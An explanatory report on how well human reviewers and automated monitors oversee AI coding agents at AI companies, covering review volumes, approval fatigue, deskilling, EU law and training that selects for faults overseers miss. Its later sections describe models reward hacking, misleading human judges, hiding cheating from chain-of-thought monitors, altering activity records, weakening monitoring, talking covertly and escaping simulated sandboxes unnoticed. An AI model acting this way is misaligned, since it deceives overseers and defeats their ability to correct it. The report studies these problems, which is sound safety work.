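Outsiders know about AI companies' routine checks mainly from what the companies choose to publish. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used that material to model a typical AI company whose agents write code, applying three hazard analysis methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. These methods treat a company as a network of controllers, such as reviewers and access policies, that each act on the feedback they receive. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed, for instance if correct information arrives too late.

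By their definition, people have lost control when they can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop changes made by AI soon enough to prevent serious harm. A working stop button is therefore not enough, as Wiener argued in 1960, because people may use it too late.

Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 places where the published descriptions were incomplete or inconsistent. Two of these concern the limits of delay and volume. Monitoring that runs thirty minutes behind may be too slow to keep up with agents, and there may be too few human reviewers for the number of code changes. The researchers could not tell whether either problem was serious, because companies don't publish the operating data needed to judge. They modelled an imaginary company, so their findings do not show that any real one has these faults.

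The public documents do not name anyone with the authority to act on a warning by pausing, restricting or rerouting a model. They name a role that can extend a model's use before an audit is complete, but no role that can withdraw it. Companies may have assigned these powers internally. If they haven't, a quick warning saves little time, because the run continues while staff work out who may stop it.

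Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures. OpenAI says an AI monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and reviews each session about thirty minutes afterward. Anthropic filters the activity through several layers of automated checks, and people read roughly thirty summaries a week.

OpenAI's figure is impressive for the volume it covers, but it doesn't measure delay. The monitor reads a session only after it ends, so it judges the first action of a two-hour session about two and a half hours after that action occurs. By then, as Help Net Security notes, the company may already have merged the agent's code into the main program. Coverage of 99.9% also leaves 10,000 of every ten million sessions unread. Pistillo and colleagues point out that OpenAI reports monitoring its models only in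 "most" settings, while Anthropic's assessment covers only its most-used internal platform.

In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. Further automated steps filtered and summarised the flagged transcripts, and people reviewed about 50 of them.

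| Anthropic's main internal platform, per week | Approximate number | Full-time readers needed at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 50 to 100 million | 210,000 to 420,000 |
| Transcripts that monitors flag | 100,000 | 420 |
| Transcripts that people review | 50 | Fewer than one |

The ten minutes are an assumption, and a long transcript would take far more. Still, no company could employ enough people to read everything, while a large company could employ the 420 people needed to read every flag. Showing people only one flag in 2,000 is therefore partly a decision about cost. It may be sensible if nearly all the flags are false alarms and the filters drop only those.

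Nobody outside the company can tell whether they do. Anthropic says it did not test the summarising and human review steps extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. OpenAI's reports imply that it escalates one to ten of every 100,000 coding sessions for review. In Anthropic's own test of auditing, described earlier, an automated summary left out two of three saboteurs whose sabotage was plain in the transcripts. A weekly sample of 50 that passes through similar summaries could have the same weakness.

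The people who work with the agents are another check, because they see the activity as it happens, but their time is also short. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person to respond. Without the wait, a session would finish in a fifth of the time, which is a strong commercial reason to stop asking people. That reason gets stronger as the rest of the work gets faster. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of that code has become the constraint. But an agent does no harm while it waits for a person. Removing the wait would give reviewers up to five times as much activity to check in the same period and less time to intervene.

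### What one company did when its output doubled

AI laboratories publish only scattered figures, so the best evidence of how review changes under pressure comes from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added.

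The company reached its target in ten months. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and with more people also contributing, the total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%.

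Percentages hide part of the change, because the total was growing. Applied to the growing total, they give roughly these numbers for every 100 pull requests that the company used to handle:

| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

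The reviewers looked at over twice as many pull requests as before and commented on more of them, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Much of the extra human reviewing consisted of approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read carefully before approving without comment, but constant approving can also wear down their attention.

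Review became slower, and pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from a first human review to approval. But the company kept pace and avoided an enormous backlog, mostly by letting work bypass its human reviewers. Managers who looked only at the number of completed pull requests would have seen a success and missed this change.

Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. This supports the view that people had been reviewing more than they needed to. But He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, and they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. The measures would also miss deliberate sabotage, because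 developers undo a change when they notice that something is broken, and a well-hidden flaw would not cause a noticeable problem.

He and his colleagues studied one company that was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in a broader study of public AI code from 224 organisations, but people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI throughout the period. The rate for pull requests with such traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors differently, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. The clearest drop was among contributors the study calls "fleet operators". Other people reviewed about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024, but later reviewed less than 30%.

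AI review tools may not make it easier for human reviewers to keep up. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said the tools improved quality and speed, but those who used them did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of review. Teams that were already overwhelmed may have been the first to adopt the tools, which would hide a real benefit. Even so, the survey gives no evidence that adding an AI reviewer is enough to solve the problem of volume.

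### Whether people need to read it all

Some developers think the falling share of human review is no problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* describes proposals for people to review only selected concerns, and quotes a rule from the software company StrongDM that people must not review code at all. The case for reading less is that most agent actions are harmless and people can undo most of the rest. For example, an agent searches a folder, runs a test, or rewrites a function whose old version remains in the project's history. Reading all of this would take attention away from the few actions that matter.

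Anthropic's monitors flag at most two in every thousand transcripts, which fits this view, although they may miss things. Some work also needs no human reader because a program can verify the result. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. They estimate that one person reading full-time would need at least 3,500 years to read the text the agents produced. But the outcome was a machine-verified proof, so nobody had to read the failed attempts. People still had to check that the formal statement expressed the question they had asked.

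A company whose staff read one transcript in a million could be safer than one whose staff read a tenth, if the first is better at choosing which to read, so the share of transcripts left unread is not a measure of danger.

Reading transcripts at random works well for finding common faults but poorly for rare ones. If one transcript in a thousand contains a certain fault, a person who reads 50 at random has about a 5% chance of seeing it, and needs to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If the fault occurs once in a million transcripts, the person needs to read about three million for the same chance. In a week with 50 million transcripts, that fault would still occur about 50 times. Anthropic's staff review about 50 transcripts a week, so they could see every case only if the filters passed on exactly those transcripts. For rare and serious faults, people therefore depend almost entirely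 on the catch rate of the automated monitors, however carefully they read what reaches them.

Whether people can undo an action depends on the type of action and how soon they learn of it. In the July incident, Hugging Face could cancel stolen credentials. But agents had also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, and deleting that dataset would not recover any copies that others had made. A change to a program is easy to reverse on the first day but hard to reverse once hundreds of later changes rely on it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* studies millions of interactions to find out how much freedom people give agents and whether the agents' actions are risky. A developer that wants to rely on undoing its agents' actions needs this kind of information about those agents, and an estimate of how long each type of action stays reversible.

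Judging actions one at a time can also make a dangerous project look harmless. The first entry on OpenAI's improvised message board was a note in which one agent asked others for a missing file. A reviewer who saw only that note might reasonably have classed it as a minor breach of the rules. The note mattered because it showed that agents meant to be isolated had found a way to talk, but only someone who could connect it with what other agents were doing could have seen that. People can safely leave most individual actions unread only if a person or a monitor is looking for patterns across them.

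## What constant reviewing does to human judgement

A person who has time to review an AI system's work may still not check it properly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. That evaluation is worth little if the person stops looking closely after a long run of harmless work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A reviewer who approves everything fails that test, even if the company records a human decision behind every action.

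### Attention when faults are rare

People who rarely find faults put less effort into looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-ray images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The volunteers had got used to answering "no" and gave up on each picture sooner.

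A more reliable system is still safer overall. In the experiment, cutting the number of tools from ten per hundred pictures to one reduced the number missed from 1.6 to 0.3. Misses fell only about fivefold, though, because the volunteers caught a smaller share of the tools when there were fewer to find. Reviewers of AI agents may face even rarer faults, since Anthropic's monitors flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand. The experiment's percentages may not apply to code review, because reading code is a different task from searching a picture, and a programmer usually has more at stake than a volunteer.

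### Trust in a system that is usually right

People also relax because they have some reason to trust a system. If an agent's last fifty changes all worked, it is sensible to spend less time on the next one. But the reviewer's record of the agent is incomplete. Reviewers learn about faults that cause a crash or an error message, while a silent fault they miss looks like another success and makes the agent seem more reliable than it is.

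*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice silent faults. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not expose the defect, and others misread the evidence. Participants' activity and confidence were therefore poor signs that they had checked the work.

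Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users. One person checked the system's work at first but later stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others only noticed that they had stopped checking when something went wrong, such as when an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same drift in real work. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public projects during 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of the reviews and the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient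 towards all code.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains the fall in comments better than justified trust does, but they had no measure of the code's quality. The agents received updates during the year and may have improved. A reviewer who sees better code will approve more of it and have less to comment on, so justified trust could also explain the fall.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency, after approving many requests, to approve more without examining them. Coding agents are likely to cause it because many of them, by default, ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. Approving takes one click, while investigating may take minutes and nearly always ends in approval anyway.

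Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Neither figure proves that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request on the screen with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

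The drop is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain most of the failure, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have cared less because the projects were not their own. They may also not have understood what they were reading. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most products show the user only a raw command on a single line. Someone who approves a short command that runs a script may not see what the script will do.

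Many users respond by switching permission requests off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all such requests. Of the 16 users studied in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read the requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request lacked the information the user needed to judge it.

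A company should be careful about treating approvals as a sign of what its users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. It also describes agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked, which even careful answers to every permission request would not have prevented.

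### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic responded by asking people for approval less often. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March, and it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. In auto mode, an AI classifier checks potentially harmful actions before they run. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

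The classifier blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with human testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, which was even lower than their overall rate. A person and the classifier together would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone.

These results come from the company that sells auto mode, and they compare it with people clicking through requests on someone else's project. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic acknowledged that people who carefully approve every action might be worse off with auto mode, and it still recommends human review for risky changes to live systems. The experiment suggests that a stream of permission requests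 is a poor way to use people, but it does not show that people are poor reviewers in general.

Auto mode also shows users fewer of the agent's actions, so they learn less about how the agent works, but they still have to take over when the classifier no longer handles approvals. A test of dangerous commands cannot measure this drawback.

### Skill that fades without practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But the routine work was also how operators kept up their skills, so they have to take over out of practice, when something unusual has gone wrong and the work is harder than normal. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated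 plant had learned to run it by hand, but their successors would not have.

A recent medical study suggests that people can quickly lose skill after they start working with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. It compares examinations that doctors carried out without the tool, before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain some of the fall.

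Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that overseeing an agent requires attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the task, and that long use of AI weakens all three. Newcomers may never acquire the knowledge. On this view, companies that rely on human oversight gradually weaken the expertise it depends on.

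The paper reviews other people's research and contains no new experiment. Much of that research concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as doctors or essay writers, rather than people whose job is to check an agent. Some of the evidence about developers comes from a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post. People who only review will probably lose the skills they no longer practise, but nobody has yet shown how fast this happens to reviewers of AI agents.

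Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan the user must track. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt while agents keep changing. These points explain why adapting may be harder, but not why it would fail.

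### Reading the agent's account first

An agent usually describes its work in a plan, progress comments and a final summary before anyone inspects it. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears, is likely to influence reviewers who read these descriptions first. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own view. Experienced developers also treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

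An agent's summary of its work also influences what the reviewer checks. Suppose an agent reports that it fixed a bug in how a program handles dates and that all the tests pass. The reviewer will probably look at the date code and the test results. If the agent also deleted a file without mentioning it, nothing in the summary would lead the reviewer to look for the deletion.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a case from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent produced a tidy file whose figures were close enough to the right answer to pass the laboratory's test. When the scientists examined its method,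 they found that it had used one fly, which happened to move at about the average speed, to stand in for all the others.

Anyone who checked only the result would have approved the method, and might then have used it on a group of flies for which it gave the wrong answer. But checking the method takes far longer. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of American presidents, leaving a record of 7,230 words. A summary would be much quicker to read, but Passi and Singh warn that an agent's explanation of its own work can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

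Anthropic dealt with this problem by hiding the agent's account from its classifier. The classifier receives the user's request and the action the agent is attempting, but none of the agent's own messages, so the agent cannot use them to get a harmful action approved. In Anthropic's tests, adding those messages together with the results of earlier actions made the classifier worse at recognising actions the user had not authorised. People may respond differently from an AI classifier, but a human reviewer can easily do something similar by looking at what changed and writing down a first opinion before reading the agent's summary.

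### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs of malfunction;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
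- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The Act also requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet because a change to the law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Most coding agents would not count as high-risk.

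The Act recognises over-trust, but awareness alone may not prevent it. The Act also sets no minimum catch rate for overseers and no limit on how many cases one person may review. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that the law assumes oversight works without giving evidence that it does. They warn that a person whose only job is to approve a computer's decision may provide just a "veneer" of oversight.

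Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight such policies require. Though meant to make systems safer, the policies can make a faulty system easier to adopt, because officials can point to a human who has the last word. If the system then causes harm, officials can blame that person instead of questioning the decision to use it. Green proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that the planned oversight works.

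Green's argument depends on how badly overseers perform. If a test shows that they catch most of a system's serious errors, their presence is a good reason to accept the system, but if they catch one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, a legal requirement for their approval mostly provides false reassurance. His demand for evidence is sensible either way, because nobody can tell how well overseers perform without testing them.

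### When human review works

People do better when they have fewer and more meaningful decisions to make. Anthropic reports that the same users refuse only 3% of its agent's individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Some rejections may reflect a change of mind rather than a fault in the plan, but people are evidently reading the plans. A plan also shows them what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command usually does not.

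The researcher who picked out all of Anthropic's planted saboteurs had only a few models to judge, enough time and a clear idea of what to look for. This is a single case involving an expert, but the researcher worked in very different conditions from someone who answers a hundred requests while trying to finish other work.

Reviewers also need to be free to refuse approval. Passi and Singh say that organisations should specify who can halt an agent, cancel its access or demand that it repeat the work, and give those people time and training. They argue that a reviewer without such powers is there mainly to take the blame. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody should review work from which they benefit, and that companies should drop targets that reward people for approving quickly. At the software company whose leadership told staff to double their output, a reviewer who rejected a change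 made the target harder to reach.

Both publications recommend much more than this. Passi co-wrote both, so their agreement is not independent support. Passi and Singh want developers to let users click on any part of a result to see the steps behind it, but report no test of this. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures, and the evidence for them varies widely. Experiments have shown that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to think about the problem themselves first, although they tend to like such systems less. Airports already test baggage screeners by showing them images of fake weapons. Other measures are new and untried, such as tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Nobody has tested all the measures together on people who oversee AI agents.

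Planted faults are probably the most useful of these measures, because they show how many faults a reviewer misses and also make faults less rare, which may help to keep the reviewer alert. A company can use the results to decide when somebody needs a break, more training or fewer cases. It can also have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI so that they keep their skills. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working for the score. Reviewers who expect planted faults might also learn to recognise them, so the planted faults have to resemble real ones.

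## How AI systems come to exploit what their overseers miss

When a reviewer approves work that contains a hidden fault, the damage is usually limited to that piece of work. But if the approval also counts as a reward in training, the model becomes more likely to produce similar work. After many thousands of such approvals, most of the faults left in the model are ones its overseers miss. This can happen without the model intending it or even detecting that anyone is checking its work.

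### Selection without intent

Training gradually removes faults that lower an answer's score, but a fault lowers the score only if the overseer notices it, so faults that the overseer misses tend to stay.

Suppose a model has 100 faults. Eighty are of an obvious kind that the overseer catches 90% of the time, and twenty are of a hidden kind that it catches 10% of the time. The overseer catches 72 of the obvious faults and 2 of the hidden ones, or 74% overall. If training removes faults in proportion to how often the overseer catches them, 8 obvious and 18 hidden faults remain. The overseer is as skilled as before, but it catches only about 9 of these 26, or 35%, because training has removed most of the faults it is good at finding.

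| | Obvious faults | Hidden faults | Total | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 | 74% |
| After one round | 8 | 18 | 26 | 35% |
| After two rounds | 0.8 | 16.2 | 17 | 14% |
| After three rounds | 0.1 | 14.6 | 14.7 | 10% |

The model improves in every round, but the developer's estimate of the catch rate goes out of date. A developer who still believes the rate is 74% and sees 9 flags after the first round will conclude that the model has about 12 faults, when it has 26. After the second round, the developer will see two or three flags and conclude that about three faults are left, when there are 17.

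The example is also too favourable to training because it assumes that faults can only disappear. In practice, a model under pressure to stop doing something visibly wrong may learn to do it in a way that is harder to see. If one in ten of the 72 obvious faults removed in the first round comes back in hidden form, the number of hidden faults rises from 20 to about 25, even though every signal available to the developer is improving.

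### From a robot claw to language models

The standard early example is a simulated robot that OpenAI described in *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the robot came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. Some of its movements happened to look like success, people preferred them, and training made them more common, even though the robot had no notion of a camera or a viewer. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that helped people judge depth, without changing the training method.

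Many similar cases circulated among researchers only as anecdotes. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 of them, including 16 that scientists recounted first-hand for the collection. They looked for surprises that arose while researchers were working on something else, and mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will manipulate people. They argue that the problem persists in modern language models, which can make it worse. The collection can't show how often this happens because it leaves out training runs in which nothing odd occurred.

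Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems. People then had a few minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Training made people approve of the answers more often without making them more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the passages and about 18 on the programs, though nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. A technique that could detect deception deliberately trained into a model did not work on these models, which is another reason to be careful with catch rates for planted faults.

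Those models were small by today's standards, and judges with an hour for each answer might have done much better. But Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2026 with an AI judge, when their model's reward rose as its accuracy fell. Developers now also rely heavily on rewards that a program can calculate, such as whether code passes its tests. These rewards don't depend on a hurried human rater, but a model can sometimes exploit gaps in the tests to pass without solving the problem.

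Models differ widely in how often they do this. The AI security company Gray Swan tests how often they chase a score instead of completing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives its figures from December 2026: 0.8% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large suggest that developers can do a lot about the kinds of cheating they know how to measure. However, the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from only 25 test scenarios, and a low rate could mean either that a model seldom cheats or that it cheats in ways the tests don't cover.

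### Penalising suspicious reasoning

If a monitor can read a model's plan to cheat in its chain of thought, the obvious next step is to penalise such plans in training. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A reasoning model they were training on programming tasks had learned to pass the tests without writing working programs, and this was often explicit in its reasoning. A weaker model that read the reasoning was good at catching the cheating, and better than one that saw only the actions.

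They then subtracted reward whenever the monitor flagged the reasoning as suspicious. At first, the model cheated less than it had without the penalty. With further training, it kept cheating at a substantial rate, but the monitor flagged little of its reasoning, so anyone relying on the monitor alone would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

As in the example of the 100 faults, some cheating was obvious because the model's reasoning revealed it, and some was hidden behind innocent-looking reasoning. The penalty acted on what the model wrote, while the reward for passing the tests still favoured cheating, so training could satisfy both by teaching the model to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. A penalty that reliably detected the cheating itself would have had a different effect. Fixing the tests so that they no longer rewarded cheating would have been better still, but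 developers often don't know which tests are faulty until the model exploits them.

The experiment showed that the damage can happen in ordinary training and that the usual indicator hides it. It used only one family of models and one type of task, so it does not show that every penalty on reasoning has this effect. OpenAI's later paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that frontier models could still generally, though not perfectly, be monitored through their reasoning.

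### Systems that know an overseer is watching

A model may also recognise that somebody is checking it and change its behaviour for that reason. In principle, researchers can distinguish this from mere selection by varying the signs of oversight and comparing what the model does. A model that responds to oversight will behave differently when it believes nobody is looking, whereas the robot would have held its claw in the same place with the camera switched off.

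Deliberate misbehaviour and habits learned in training call for different detectors. A monitor that reads reasoning is well placed to catch a model that thinks about its overseer, as long as the model does that thinking in text. The monitor has much less evidence when the fault is a habit the model never thinks about. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, writes that models which deliberately do something bad can usually be caught today, whereas faults the model itself isn't aware of are usually much harder to find.

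Recent models do notice when they may be tested or watched. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the institute's tests, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote markedly less reasoning once it told them that a monitor was watching. Some of its agents also tried to alter their own activity records or weaken the monitoring of internal work, but in those cases they were open about it in their reasoning.

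Noticing a test does not mean a model will cheat on it. A model that considers in 96% of runs whether it is being tested may behave the same way whatever it concludes. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports an OpenAI finding that models which reasoned more about how they were being tested followed warnings more often in real work than in comparable tests. For those models, the tests would have made behaviour look worse than it was. Once a model can tell tests from real work, its behaviour in one is weaker evidence of how it behaves in the other.

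Selection can also produce this kind of awareness. If overseers examine a model only in settings that look like tests, training rewards good behaviour only in those settings. A model that behaves well only when a situation looks like a test then gets the same reward as one that always behaves well. Which of the two training produces depends on factors that the overseers' scores don't measure.

### Two early accounts of where this leads

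*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 research behind the robot experiment, describes how the same process might play out across a whole society. Christiano argued that machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, but does less to help them get what they want. It is easier to train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. The measure and the goal improve together for a while, but later the easiest way to improve the measure is to interfere with the reporting.

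In the first part of Christiano's essay, companies and governments adopt AI systems that score well, the scores keep improving, and people gradually lose the ability to say what has gone wrong. None of this requires an AI system to want power. The second part adds systems that do seek influence. Such a system would perform well in training to gain trust, so selecting for good performance would not remove it. Christiano feared that many such systems might fail together during a larger crisis, when people could no longer do without them.

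*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) imagines a world in which people hand over factories, investment and security to AI systems that they understand less and less, and use other AI systems to check them. When something goes wrong, people investigate, add sensors and audits, and train the systems to do well on the new checks. This fixes the visible problems each time but leaves those that the latest checks miss, until the measurements people rely on no longer reflect what is happening.

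Christiano introduced this as a story in which alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society responds more competently than he expected, and the outcome is still worse than he expected. It is therefore best read as a possible mechanism rather than his forecast. Its weak point is that people in the story never find a good measure that was kept out of training. Real institutions sometimes do. Tax inspectors turn up unannounced and journalists talk to former employees, and neither method depends on the figures that an organisation has learned to improve. Whether anything comparable will exist for AI systems that people can't follow is largely the question that the UK AI Security Institute took up in 2026.

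### What weakened in 2026

In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, examined five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal activations, the way it stores memories, and training that makes it more honest. Drawing partly on expert interviews, they found more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. For the most serious ones, they also estimated how likely each was to occur before AI research becomes fully automated, with "likely" meaning a 55% to 75% chance. These estimates are judgements, not measurements, and the experts disagreed about some of the most important points, including whether future models will reason in internal states that nobody can read, which would remove the most informative of the five sources.

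On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on the institute's tests of new models before release. Many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. 凤凰网科技 gives figures for three of these properties.

The first is how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning, since a monitor can't read unwritten reasoning. The institute gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it had managed problems estimated to take about six minutes.

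The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often a model would do this without being told to.

In the third test, researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model whose developer the institute did not name. These percentages leave out refusals. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused 64% of the time, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched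 off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

OpenAI's tests show how quickly models can get better at controlling their own reasoning. In March 2026, it measured how well models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time in long passages of reasoning. OpenAI concluded that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time. In a later comparison on shorter passages, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%.

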